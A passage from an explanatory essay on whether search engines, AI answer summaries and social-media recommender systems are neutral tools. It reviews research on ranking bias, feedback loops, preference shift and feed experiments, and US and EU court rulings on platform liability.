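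Search engines did not necessarily cause the pattern of links, because well-known pages would attract more links even if everyone found them through friends. The estimate of sixty is an extreme case because the model assumes that people depend entirely on one ranking.

*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006), by Santo Fortunato and colleagues, tested the fear against actual traffic by measuring how many more visits a site gets if it has ten times as many incoming links. If people only surfed at random, it should get about ten times as many visits. If everyone used search engines and wanted the same things, the paper's model predicted about sixty times as many. In the data, it got only about six times as many, fewer than either model predicted.

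They attributed this to the variety of people's searches. In one of Grimmelmann's examples, someone who looks up Mongolian gerbils finds a site that is famous only among gerbil owners and that she would probably not have found by surfing. Search can therefore spread attention across the web as a whole. Entrenchment could still occur within a topic, where the leading gerbil site may be hard for a better newcomer to displace. The two studies measured different things, and both effects can occur at once.

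Some people have used the loop deliberately. In 2001 a student named Adam Mathes noticed that Google used the words of a link to decide what the linked page was about. He asked his readers to link to a friend's home page with the words "talentless hack", and within weeks the friend was the top result for that phrase. The campaigners against Jew Watch promoted a Wikipedia article the same way. Neo-Nazi sites responded by linking to Jew Watch, but the article eventually ranked above it. When Google was revising its algorithm after an outcry over searches about the Holocaust, the journalist Danny Sullivan pointed out that searches prompted by the controversy might also be changing the results (Fortune (2016)).

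A search engine therefore fails the condition of stability, because its results depend partly on how people have reacted to earlier results. This form of feedback draws on the public as a whole, whereas recommender systems also adapt to each user.

### Rankings and undecided voters

Researchers can test what a biased ranking does even if nobody can say what the correct order is. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson did so in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters, published in 2015 as *The search engine manipulation effect*. In each of the first three, 102 people in San Diego read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election and said whom they would vote for. They then had 15 minutes to research the candidates with an imitation search engine. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but one group saw the pages favourable to Julia Gillard first, another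 saw those favourable to Tony Abbott first, and a third saw a mixture. Afterwards, the participants said again whom they would vote for.

The researchers measured the percentage rise in the number of people who supported the favoured candidate. If 50 people in a group of 100 supported her before the search and 70 did afterwards, the rise would be 40%. In San Diego it ranged from 37% to 63%, and in an online experiment with 2,100 Americans it was 37%. When the researchers disguised the bias by moving one page for the opposing candidate near the top of the results, fewer people noticed it, and in one experiment no one did.

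In an evenly divided group, a 37% rise in a candidate's support means that about 18 people in every 100 switched, not 37. The Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates and had no other source of information. The last experiment was more realistic because it tested 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, and the rise was only about 11%. It measured preferences immediately after the search, so the effect may have faded before people voted. The experiments showed what a deliberately biased engine could do, but gave no evidence that any company had ranked candidates this way.

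A shift of five or six people in every hundred undecided voters could still decide a close election. The result also counts against the mere-tool claim, because participants were free to open any page in any order. In a follow-up study in 2017 with 3,600 people, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues warned some of them that the ranking was biased. The warning helped participants correct for the bias, cutting the rise in support for the favored candidate from 39% to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. Only alternating the pages for the two candidates eliminated it.

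### The "Google effect" on memory

In the 2010s, many people claimed that search engines were also weakening people's memories. The claim came largely from *Google Effects on Memory*, which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in Science in 2011. In one experiment, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer than those who believed it would erase them. In another, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. They were slower with words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that difficult questions made people think of computers.

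In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published the results of repeating 21 social-science experiments from Nature and Science. Thirteen held up, but the colour-naming experiment did not. They did not repeat the experiment on saved statements, though many people took their results as a refutation of the whole Google effect. J. N. Schooler and B. C. Storm tested the saved-statements experiment in 2021 and found that people remembered saved information less well if they had reason to think the computer saved it reliably.

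The surviving evidence supports a fairly modest claim, that people make less effort to remember something when they trust that they can look it up, as they presumably also did with address books. Nobody in these experiments lost a general ability to remember. But someone who relies on a search engine for more facts remembers fewer that she could use to check its next answer.

### From lists of links to written answers

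A user given a list of links still has to open pages, compare them and form a conclusion. Google's AI Overviews, introduced widely in the United States in 2024, take over much of that work. A language model writes a summary that appears above the results, with links to some sources. Chatbots that search the web do the same in conversation. Both kinds of system select sources, process their text and produce a conclusion, which makes them much closer to MYCIN than to an index.

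Few people click through to the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. The Pew Research Center analysed almost 69,000 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025, and 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary, compared with 15% of those without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1%. Google objected that the searches were not representative. Summaries also appeared more often for long questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%, though the 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison.

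Not clicking through is harmless if the answer is right, but measured accuracy varies between tests. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, for instance because a link did not support the claim, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The rate may be lower for other subjects, because news changes quickly and broadcasters apply strict standards and compete with these assistants for readers.

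In April 2026, The New York Times published a test of Google's own summaries that had better accuracy results. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Google criticised the test because its question set contained errors, and the questions were harder than most ordinary searches. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

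That second trend matters more for checking. Someone who opens a source and finds that it does not support the answer would normally doubt the answer. But if more than half of the correct answers are also unsupported by their sources, this tells her little. She has to search for other pages and compare them, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but the experiments with rigged calculators suggest that people seldom check a device that is nearly always right.

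## Do recommender systems change the people they serve?

Unlike a search engine, a recommender system picks videos, posts or products for people without needing a query. It uses records of what a person and other users did before to predict what she will respond to. On social media the result is a feed, a list of posts that continues for as long as she scrolls.

Companies often argue that their feeds only show people what they want, which would mean that a feed full of political anger reflects its reader's tastes and not the company's choices. In *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, objected to critics who portray users as "powerless victims" of manipulative systems. City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quotes his warning against "the false comfort that we have simply been manipulated by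 machines".

The full title of Clegg's essay adds "It Takes Two to Tango", which gives the algorithm a more active part than the mere-tool claim does. He accepted that companies should be more open about their algorithms and give users more control, and Facebook began to let people switch to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objected that he assumed users were rational and made informed decisions. But people don't have to be perfectly rational to know what they enjoy. A more serious problem is that companies infer what people want from their clicks, and the feed may partly shape both the clicks and the wants.

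### How the loop works

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the system Twitter used in April 2023. It predicted whether a user would respond to a post in any of ten ways, such as retweeting it, replying to it or spending at least two minutes on it. The reply category covered both angry replies to strangers and kind replies to friends.

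A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to each post it could show her, ranks the posts by those predictions and shows her the top ones. It records what she does, and engineers retrain it on the new records, so her responses affect what she sees later. The records don't show whether she would have liked the posts that ranked too low to appear. The hiring example had the same gap for rejected applicants.

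Suppose a platform has two equally good videos, and viewers are equally likely to click on either. By chance, the first video has had three clicks and the second has had one. The platform shows one video at a time and uses the click counts to decide which. If it shows the videos in proportion to their click counts, the first gets 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the displays. If it uses the squares of the click counts, the first gets 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The table shows these shares and what they become after one more click on either video.

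| Clicks on the two videos | First video's share of displays, in proportion to clicks | First video's share of displays, in proportion to squared clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (now) | 75% | 90% |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 69% |

Because the videos are equally good, each one's chance of getting the next click equals its share of the displays. Under the proportional rule, the first video's share has a 75% chance of rising to 80% and a 25% chance of falling to 60%. Its expected share is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, the same as before. Nothing pulls the videos back towards equal shares, so the effect of early luck persists. The second video still gets clicks, and it has a one in eight chance of being ahead in the long run.

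Under the squared rule, the leader's average share after the next click is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 69%, or about 92%. That is up from 90%, so its share tends to grow, which makes its next click more likely. A lead gained by early luck therefore tends to last. There is about a 68% chance that the second video never gets another click, and anyone who looked at the records afterwards would think that people greatly preferred the first.

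A lead is less secure on real platforms than in this example because they add new items all the time and tailor their recommendations to each user. Designers can also give recent clicks more weight than old ones, which stops the same items from staying at the top for ever.

### Biased records and changed tastes

Nobody's tastes changed in the example, but the records became biased, exaggerating how much people liked the first video. Under the squared rule, people also saw a narrower range of videos. A feed may also change people's preferences, as when someone who has watched fifty videos about knives starts to care about knives. Clicks alone are not enough to tell these effects apart, because each can lead to more clicks on the same few things. But the effects have different remedies. Better data would help a company that has misjudged its users' tastes, but it may not help one that has changed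 them, because that company may already be serving the new tastes very accurately.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied the effect of biased records by simulating 100 users whose tastes never changed. They offered the users new items in every round and tried several kinds of recommender. When they trained a recommender only once, the users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect wore off. When they retrained it in every round on clicks it had influenced, the choices became more alike than the users' preferences warranted, with no extra benefit to the users. This happened with every recommender except one that chose at random. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had converged most with those of the user most like them. Chaney and colleagues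 suspect that people with unusual tastes are the most likely to lose out.

The same bias makes recommenders harder to test. Companies and researchers often evaluate a new recommender by how well it predicts old clicks. If an earlier recommender influenced those clicks, the test favours new recommenders that resemble the earlier one. So the people who run a feed may also have trouble checking it, even though they can see records that its users cannot.

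Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then considered what would happen if tastes could also change. In the model in their paper, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a user's interest in an item changes slightly each time she sees it, in a direction that depends on whether she clicks. They proved that under fairly mild conditions her interest eventually becomes extreme if the system never stops showing her the item. In their simulations, the recommenders with the most accurate information about the user's interests drove those interests to extremes fastest, and even random recommendations did so slowly. Steadily adding new items could prevent the drift, because the system then did not have to show any item very often. Mixing in some random choices usually slowed the drift, but could also speed it up by uncovering the items in which her interest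 was most self-reinforcing.

The result about accuracy counts against the defence that feeds reflect demand, because a company that gets better at satisfying people's present tastes may also change them faster. However, the result assumes that seeing more of something keeps increasing people's interest in it. People also get bored, and someone who has seen enough videos about knives may want something else.

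If a company rates a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by getting better at predicting users, but also by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy news site where both were possible. Showing an article always increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who were not interested in the top article became less likely to come back. Some recommenders learned in the ordinary way, while others learned in groups of twenty, in which the training program regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate.

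The recommenders trained in groups became accurate sooner, but their readers' interests also drifted further, and the audience usually ended up as a single type of reader. Selection favoured recommenders whose readers had become more predictable, although nobody had programmed the recommenders to change their readers and they had no plan to do so. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the site on purpose, so the experiment shows only that a change in training can increase it. It also illustrates how an audience can change without anyone changing her mind. If a site bores its moderate readers until they leave, its audience becomes more extreme.

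Some companies train recommenders to maximise engagement over long periods, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so moving users towards those tastes increases total engagement. In their simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drew users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next click did the same more weakly.

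Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers should predict how a recommender will shift users' preferences before releasing it, and penalise it for moving them far from where they would have gone "naturally". They used the effect of random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change. This is an odd standard, since few people would stay long on a platform that chose at random, but they offered it only as a cautious starting point. The simulations show how a feed could change people's preferences, but they cannot establish that any real feed does, and Carroll and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind happens in practice.

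### Do people want what their feeds show them?

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten posts chosen by Twitter's system and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each post whether the user wanted to see more like it. Overall, users preferred the system's choices by 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny difference compared with how widely their answers varied. For political posts, they preferred the newest ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

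The posts the system chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations each), and much angrier (by 0.47). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform when the system chose their posts than when they were shown the newest ones. So the defence that feeds give people what they want is at best half true for politics, where people spent time on posts they said they would rather not see.

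Some people probably enjoy a quarrel more than they admit, so a defender of feeds could reply that behaviour shows what people want more accurately than a survey does. But attention is not a reliable sign of approval either, since drivers slow down to look at a crash without wanting more crashes.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what users would have seen if the platform had ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards her opponents. Ranking posts by what people say they want might therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

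There is good evidence that people's own choices explain much of what they see. Many critics had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers step by step to extreme videos. Later studies, reviewed by Milli and colleagues, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. A 2015 study of Facebook by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues found that individual choices did more than the algorithm to limit people to views they agreed with. Jiang and colleagues cite this study to support their view that a recommender can speed up or slow a drift in someone's interests but does not determine whether it happens.

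Echo chambers were also less common than many people feared. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed what American adults saw on Facebook in summer 2020. The median user got about half of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from those on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and explicitly political posts made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

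### Experiments on real feeds

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether like-minded content affects attitudes, as part of a large collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta had no right to block the results. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, the researchers reduced the amount of like-minded content in the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users. Among the 23,377 participants, the treated group's feeds contained 36.2% like-minded content, compared with 53.7% for the others. The treated group saw less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

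The treated users also responded to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. That fits the view that their tastes did not come from the feed's ranking, or at least that three months was too short to change them.

In the same project, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. According to IDDP (2023), an institute at George Washington University that summarised the study, these users saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, adds that reducing reshared posts made no difference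 to attitudes either.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed quickly transforms its users' politics. They are weaker evidence about whether feeds contributed to polarisation in the first place, because removing a cause does not always undo its effects. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, says the findings show the limits of changing feeds to depolarise people, which is a narrower claim than saying that feeds are harmless.

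Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostile posts, such as those expressing animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. After three days of unchanged feeds, the extension moved hostile posts down for some users and added more for others for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

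Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The size of the effects is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warming. The researchers also took their final measurements only a day after the experiment. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in the final survey.

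Two other findings matter more for the mere-tool claim. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so a change in the feed could influence them without their knowing there was anything to correct. Moving hostile posts down also had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. If that holds in larger studies, companies have more freedom than their defence implies, because people may still want to read a less hostile feed.

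Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking of their own design, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined X's own algorithm. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X already let users choose their feed, so some participants had been using each kind beforehand, and the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

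Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect, as on Facebook and Instagram. But switching it on made people's opinions on current issues more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

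The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may come from the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm promoted posts by political activists and showed far fewer from news organisations. Among people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Gauthier and colleagues then compared the newest-first feeds that the switchers would have seen if they had switched back with the feeds of those who had not switched. The switchers' feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

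Here the feedback loop was measured on a real platform. The algorithm's selections changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts supplied later posts even when the algorithm was off. This makes the option of switching to a newest-first feed less reassuring, because a person who switches after years on an algorithmic feed will still see posts from accounts the algorithm introduced her to.

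The asymmetry has other possible explanations. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the newest-first feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways that made them react more strongly. The opinion shift also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023. Still, the results are closer to those from Facebook than they first appear, since an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is about the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

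### What short experiments can miss

An experiment that lasts a few weeks can establish that a feed causes a change and can rule out large, rapid effects, but it is much less informative about a feedback loop that takes years. In the experiments on Facebook, participants had already built their networks of friends and pages while an algorithm ranked their feeds. The researchers could change what participants saw next, but could not give them the friends, habits and opinions they would have had without the algorithm.

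These experiments also change only some people's feeds. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, writers may learn to produce more of them, and those posts then reach people in both the treated group and the control group. Comparing the groups cannot detect an effect they share. Milli and colleagues raise this point about their own study, and add that their newest-first comparison feeds already reflected which accounts the algorithm had led people to follow.

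Some attitudes may be slow to change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that this is why opinions on current issues moved while party loyalty did not. But the findings are equally compatible with feeds never changing party loyalty, so it would be a mistake to assume that every null result is a slow effect researchers have not yet detected.

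The short experiments settle little about long-term effects. If a feed changed some attitude by 0.05 standard deviations every three months, the Facebook experiment could not have ruled out a change that small, but after five years it would add up to a full standard deviation, which is a very large effect. Short-term effects cannot all accumulate, though. If a hostile feed cooled people towards the other party by another 2.48 degrees every week, they would cool by 129 degrees in a year, which is impossible on a 100-degree scale. Most of that effect must fade or level off. Researchers could learn more by assigning new users to different feeds when they join and following them for years, and by changing the feeds of whole communities so that writers respond as well. Both would need a company's cooperation.

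### Tastes as a test of the feed

Recommender systems fail the condition of stability even if they never change anyone's politics, because engineers retrain them on how people responded to the systems' earlier selections. They do better on the condition of control, since a user can close the app. The user sets only part of the aim. She decides to look for entertainment or news, but the company decides that her replies and the time she spends on a post count as success, and the system chooses the posts.

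A recommender system is especially hard to check if it changes its users' preferences. A carpenter can test a shelf with a spirit level, which the hammer has not altered. The user of a feed judges it by her own tastes, and if the feed has altered them, she may be satisfied with it for that very reason. The company's usual measures would not reveal the problem either, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still appear to perform well as long as she stayed engaged.

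Users still bear some responsibility, since they choose whom to follow, and someone who seeks out extreme channels and subscribes to them is responsible for much of what she then sees. But the company shares responsibility for a feed's foreseeable effects, because it chose what to count as success and could have chosen differently. "It takes two to tango" is a fair description of this arrangement, provided that the company acknowledges its own part. The question of the company's responsibility has now reached the courts.

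## How have courts separated tools from decision-makers?

Judges have to define "just a tool" more precisely than people do in ordinary arguments about feeds and chatbots, because a company's liability may depend on whether it only supplied a tool or took part in what happened. They have drawn the line in several places, mainly because they were applying different laws.

### Section 230 and "neutral tools"

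In the United States, most disputes about online platforms begin with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Congress passed it after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a libellous message on one of its financial boards. Prodigy had deleted other messages for bad taste, and the court thought this made it a publisher. Its rival CompuServe had escaped liability in a similar case because it reviewed nothing in advance. Prodigy received over 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all, so under these rulings its safest policy would have been to delete none.

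Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But a service loses the protection if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

The words "in part" were central to a dispute about Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus the kinds of people they would live with. Two fair-housing groups sued, arguing that a housing broker could not lawfully ask such questions in person. The site replied that its users supplied the answers and took the last step before publication. Kozinski (2008), writing for the majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western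 states, rejected this argument in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*. He wrote that a projectionist may push the last button before a film appears on the screen, but that this does not make him its sole producer.

Under Kozinski's test, a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". He applied the test to each part of the site separately. The company had written the questions and the menus, so it had no immunity for them. It also had none for its search and email systems, which used the answers to hide listings. A gay man, for example, would not hear about a room whose owner accepted only straight tenants. But the company was immune for an open box labelled "Additional Comments", even when subscribers used it to ask for a white roommate, because it had not told them what to write. Similarly, a general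 search engine is a "neutral tool" when someone types "white roommate" into it.

Judge McKeown objected in her dissent that every website sorts and searches, and that the majority had left companies unsure where immunity ended. The law professor Goldman (2008), in *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc*, suspected that the majority had implicitly ranked housing law above Section 230. Four years later the same court held that fair-housing law does not cover the choice of a roommate. Roommates.com therefore won the case even without immunity, because it had not contributed to anything unlawful.

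### Is a recommendation a tool or a message?

Courts then had to apply the test to sites that wrote no posts themselves but chose which ones to show each user. On Experience Project, anonymous users joined groups with names ranging from "I like dogs" to "I Love Heroin". The site used algorithms to recommend groups and emailed members about new posts in their groups. Wesley Greer, who had become addicted after a doctor overprescribed painkillers, asked in one group where he could buy heroin. The site notified him when a dealer posted there. He bought what he thought was heroin and died the next day of fentanyl poisoning.

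His mother's complaint said that the site had trapped addicts in "a feedback loop of continual entreaties to connect with drug dealers". Goldman (2017), in *Social Networking Site Isn’t Liable for User’s Overdose of Drugs*, reports that the trial judge called recommendations and alerts "ordinary, neutral functions" of social networks. The Ninth Circuit agreed, and Nelson (2019), in *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, described these functions as "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". She compared the site to the open comment box on Roommates.com because it had not required or encouraged anyone to post about heroin.

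The meaning of "neutral" had changed. A person who types "white roommate" into a search engine chooses those words, and the engine searches for them. Greer chose to post his question, but he did not choose which groups the site would recommend to him. The site was neutral only in that it treated the topic of heroin the same way as the topic of dogs. A student note in the Golden Gate University Law Review, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, accepts the result but argues that the court never adequately defined "content-neutral".

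In the same year, the federal appeals court in New York decided Force v. Facebook. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives claimed that Facebook's algorithms had shown the group's posts to people likely to sympathise with it. The majority replied that publishers have always matched material with readers. It reasoned that putting an article on a home page also recommends it, and that a publisher does not lose its legal protection by becoming very good at publishing. Courthouse News' *Facebook not liable for connecting terrorists among users* reports that the court split 2–1. Chief Judge Katzmann, who dissented in part, thought that Facebook was using its algorithms "to create and communicate its own message" that a particular reader would like a particular post.

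Facebook did not have to be passive to win this case. Section 230 protects online services when they exercise judgement over other people's material, as an editor does in deciding what goes on the front page. The Supreme Court declined to review either ruling in May 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group Inc* and the Supreme Court's *Force v. Facebook, Inc* (2020). In 2023 it heard a similar case, Gonzalez v. Google, but left the question about Section 230 open.

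Shwartz (2024) reached the opposite result in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. According to the complaint, TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died after imitating it. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a feed reflecting a platform's editorial judgements is the platform's own "expressive product", which the First Amendment protects. Shwartz therefore concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, so it did not protect TikTok from a claim about the recommendation.

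She limited the holding in a footnote. If Nylah had found the video by searching for it, TikTok might have been more like a collection of other people's videos than a promoter of them. She also acknowledged that her view might depart from the two 2019 rulings.

Critics attacked the court's reasoning from both sides. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) points out that the Supreme Court was discussing how platforms arrange other people's speech, and that nothing in its opinion made that arrangement the platform's own speech under Section 230. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) agrees that the claim about TikTok's design should go ahead but doubts the court's reasoning.

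If choosing and arranging posts makes them the company's own speech, as Shwartz argues, a company is again safest from liability when it chooses nothing, which is the situation Congress wanted to end after the Prodigy case. But it is hard to accept that a feed is a company's own expression when a state tries to regulate it and somebody else's when a parent sues. Google's two defences of its rankings had raised the same difficulty.

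Judge Matey, who wrote separately in the TikTok case, thought Section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing and recommending them to children after it had learned, according to the complaint, that several had died. On his reading, liability would depend on what the company knew and did, so judges would not have to decide whether an algorithm speaks.

The appeals court decided only that the lawsuit could continue, not that TikTok was responsible for the death. Not all courts have followed it. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), the federal appeals court in Virginia held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations can therefore depend on where in the United States someone sues.

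### The trials over addictive design

Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over how an app works rather than what people posted on it. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the first such case to reach a verdict in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without the user requesting it. After a five-week trial in early 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

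A "substantial factor" need not be the only one, so the verdict leaves room for other causes, including Kaley's own choices. But it contradicts the claim that the user caused the *whole* effect. The verdict bears most directly on the condition of control, because autoplay keeps going unless the viewer stops it, and a child may be worse at stopping it than an adult.

The companies' lawyers repeatedly questioned whether the case was about content. The question is fair, since autoplay would hardly keep a child awake if the videos were boring. But a company can show the same videos with or without autoplay, so content does not explain everything. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

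Few of the later cases have produced a ruling. A Florida teenager dropped his lawsuit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The next Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Meta and then Snap settled (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*; Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

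The settlements show that the companies considered these lawsuits a serious risk. They are much weaker evidence that the companies' designs caused the harm, because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid a trial. Whether a platform can be liable for its design despite Section 230 remains unsettled until the appeals courts rule on Kaley's case.

### "Technical, automatic and passive"

European judges have tied immunity more openly to what a company knows and controls. In Google France (2010), Louis Vuitton complained that people who searched for its name saw advertisements for imitations. Google let advertisers choose trademarks as keywords, even combined with words such as "copy". Under European law, companies that stored information for others were not liable for it if they did not know it was unlawful, or if they removed it promptly once they knew. The Court of Justice of the European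 Union held that this exemption could cover Google's storage of the advertisements if its role was neutral, meaning "technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew about nor controlled the data it stored.

The court did not decide whether Google met this standard, but it told the French courts what to consider. Charging for advertisements and matching keywords with searches were not enough to make Google active. Helping to write the advertisement or choose the keywords would count against Google. This resembles the Roommates.com test, because both depend on whether the company helped produce the material in dispute.

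Four years later, in Google Spain (2014), the same court held Google responsible for its own handling of personal data. Mario Costeja González found that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property for social-security debts. Google argued that its engine processed whatever was on the web without distinguishing personal data from anything else. The court ruled that this made no difference, because Google had decided why and how its engine would collect, index and display information and was therefore the "controller" of that processing. A search for a person's name also combines scattered pages that people might not otherwise have connected into a profile. People could therefore ask Google to remove such a result even if the newspaper was entitled to keep the page.

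Automatic operation helped Google in the first ruling but not in the second because the laws cover different things. The exemption for hosts concerns a company's responsibility for what its customers store, and a company that cannot see an advertisement has a reasonable excuse. Data-protection law concerns the decision to process people's data at all, and Google had made that decision.

Both principles survive, though the balance between them has shifted. The exemption for hosts is now in the Digital Services Act of 2022. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that recommending videos according to users' preferences does not by itself give a platform specific knowledge of illegal ones. But in Russmedia (2025) it held that a Romanian marketplace was jointly responsible for the personal data in its users' advertisements, and could not use the exemption to avoid its data-protection duties.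 An unknown person had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it.

### Software that rejects, promises and shops

Delegation is most directly at issue in the cases about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from the company Workday, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

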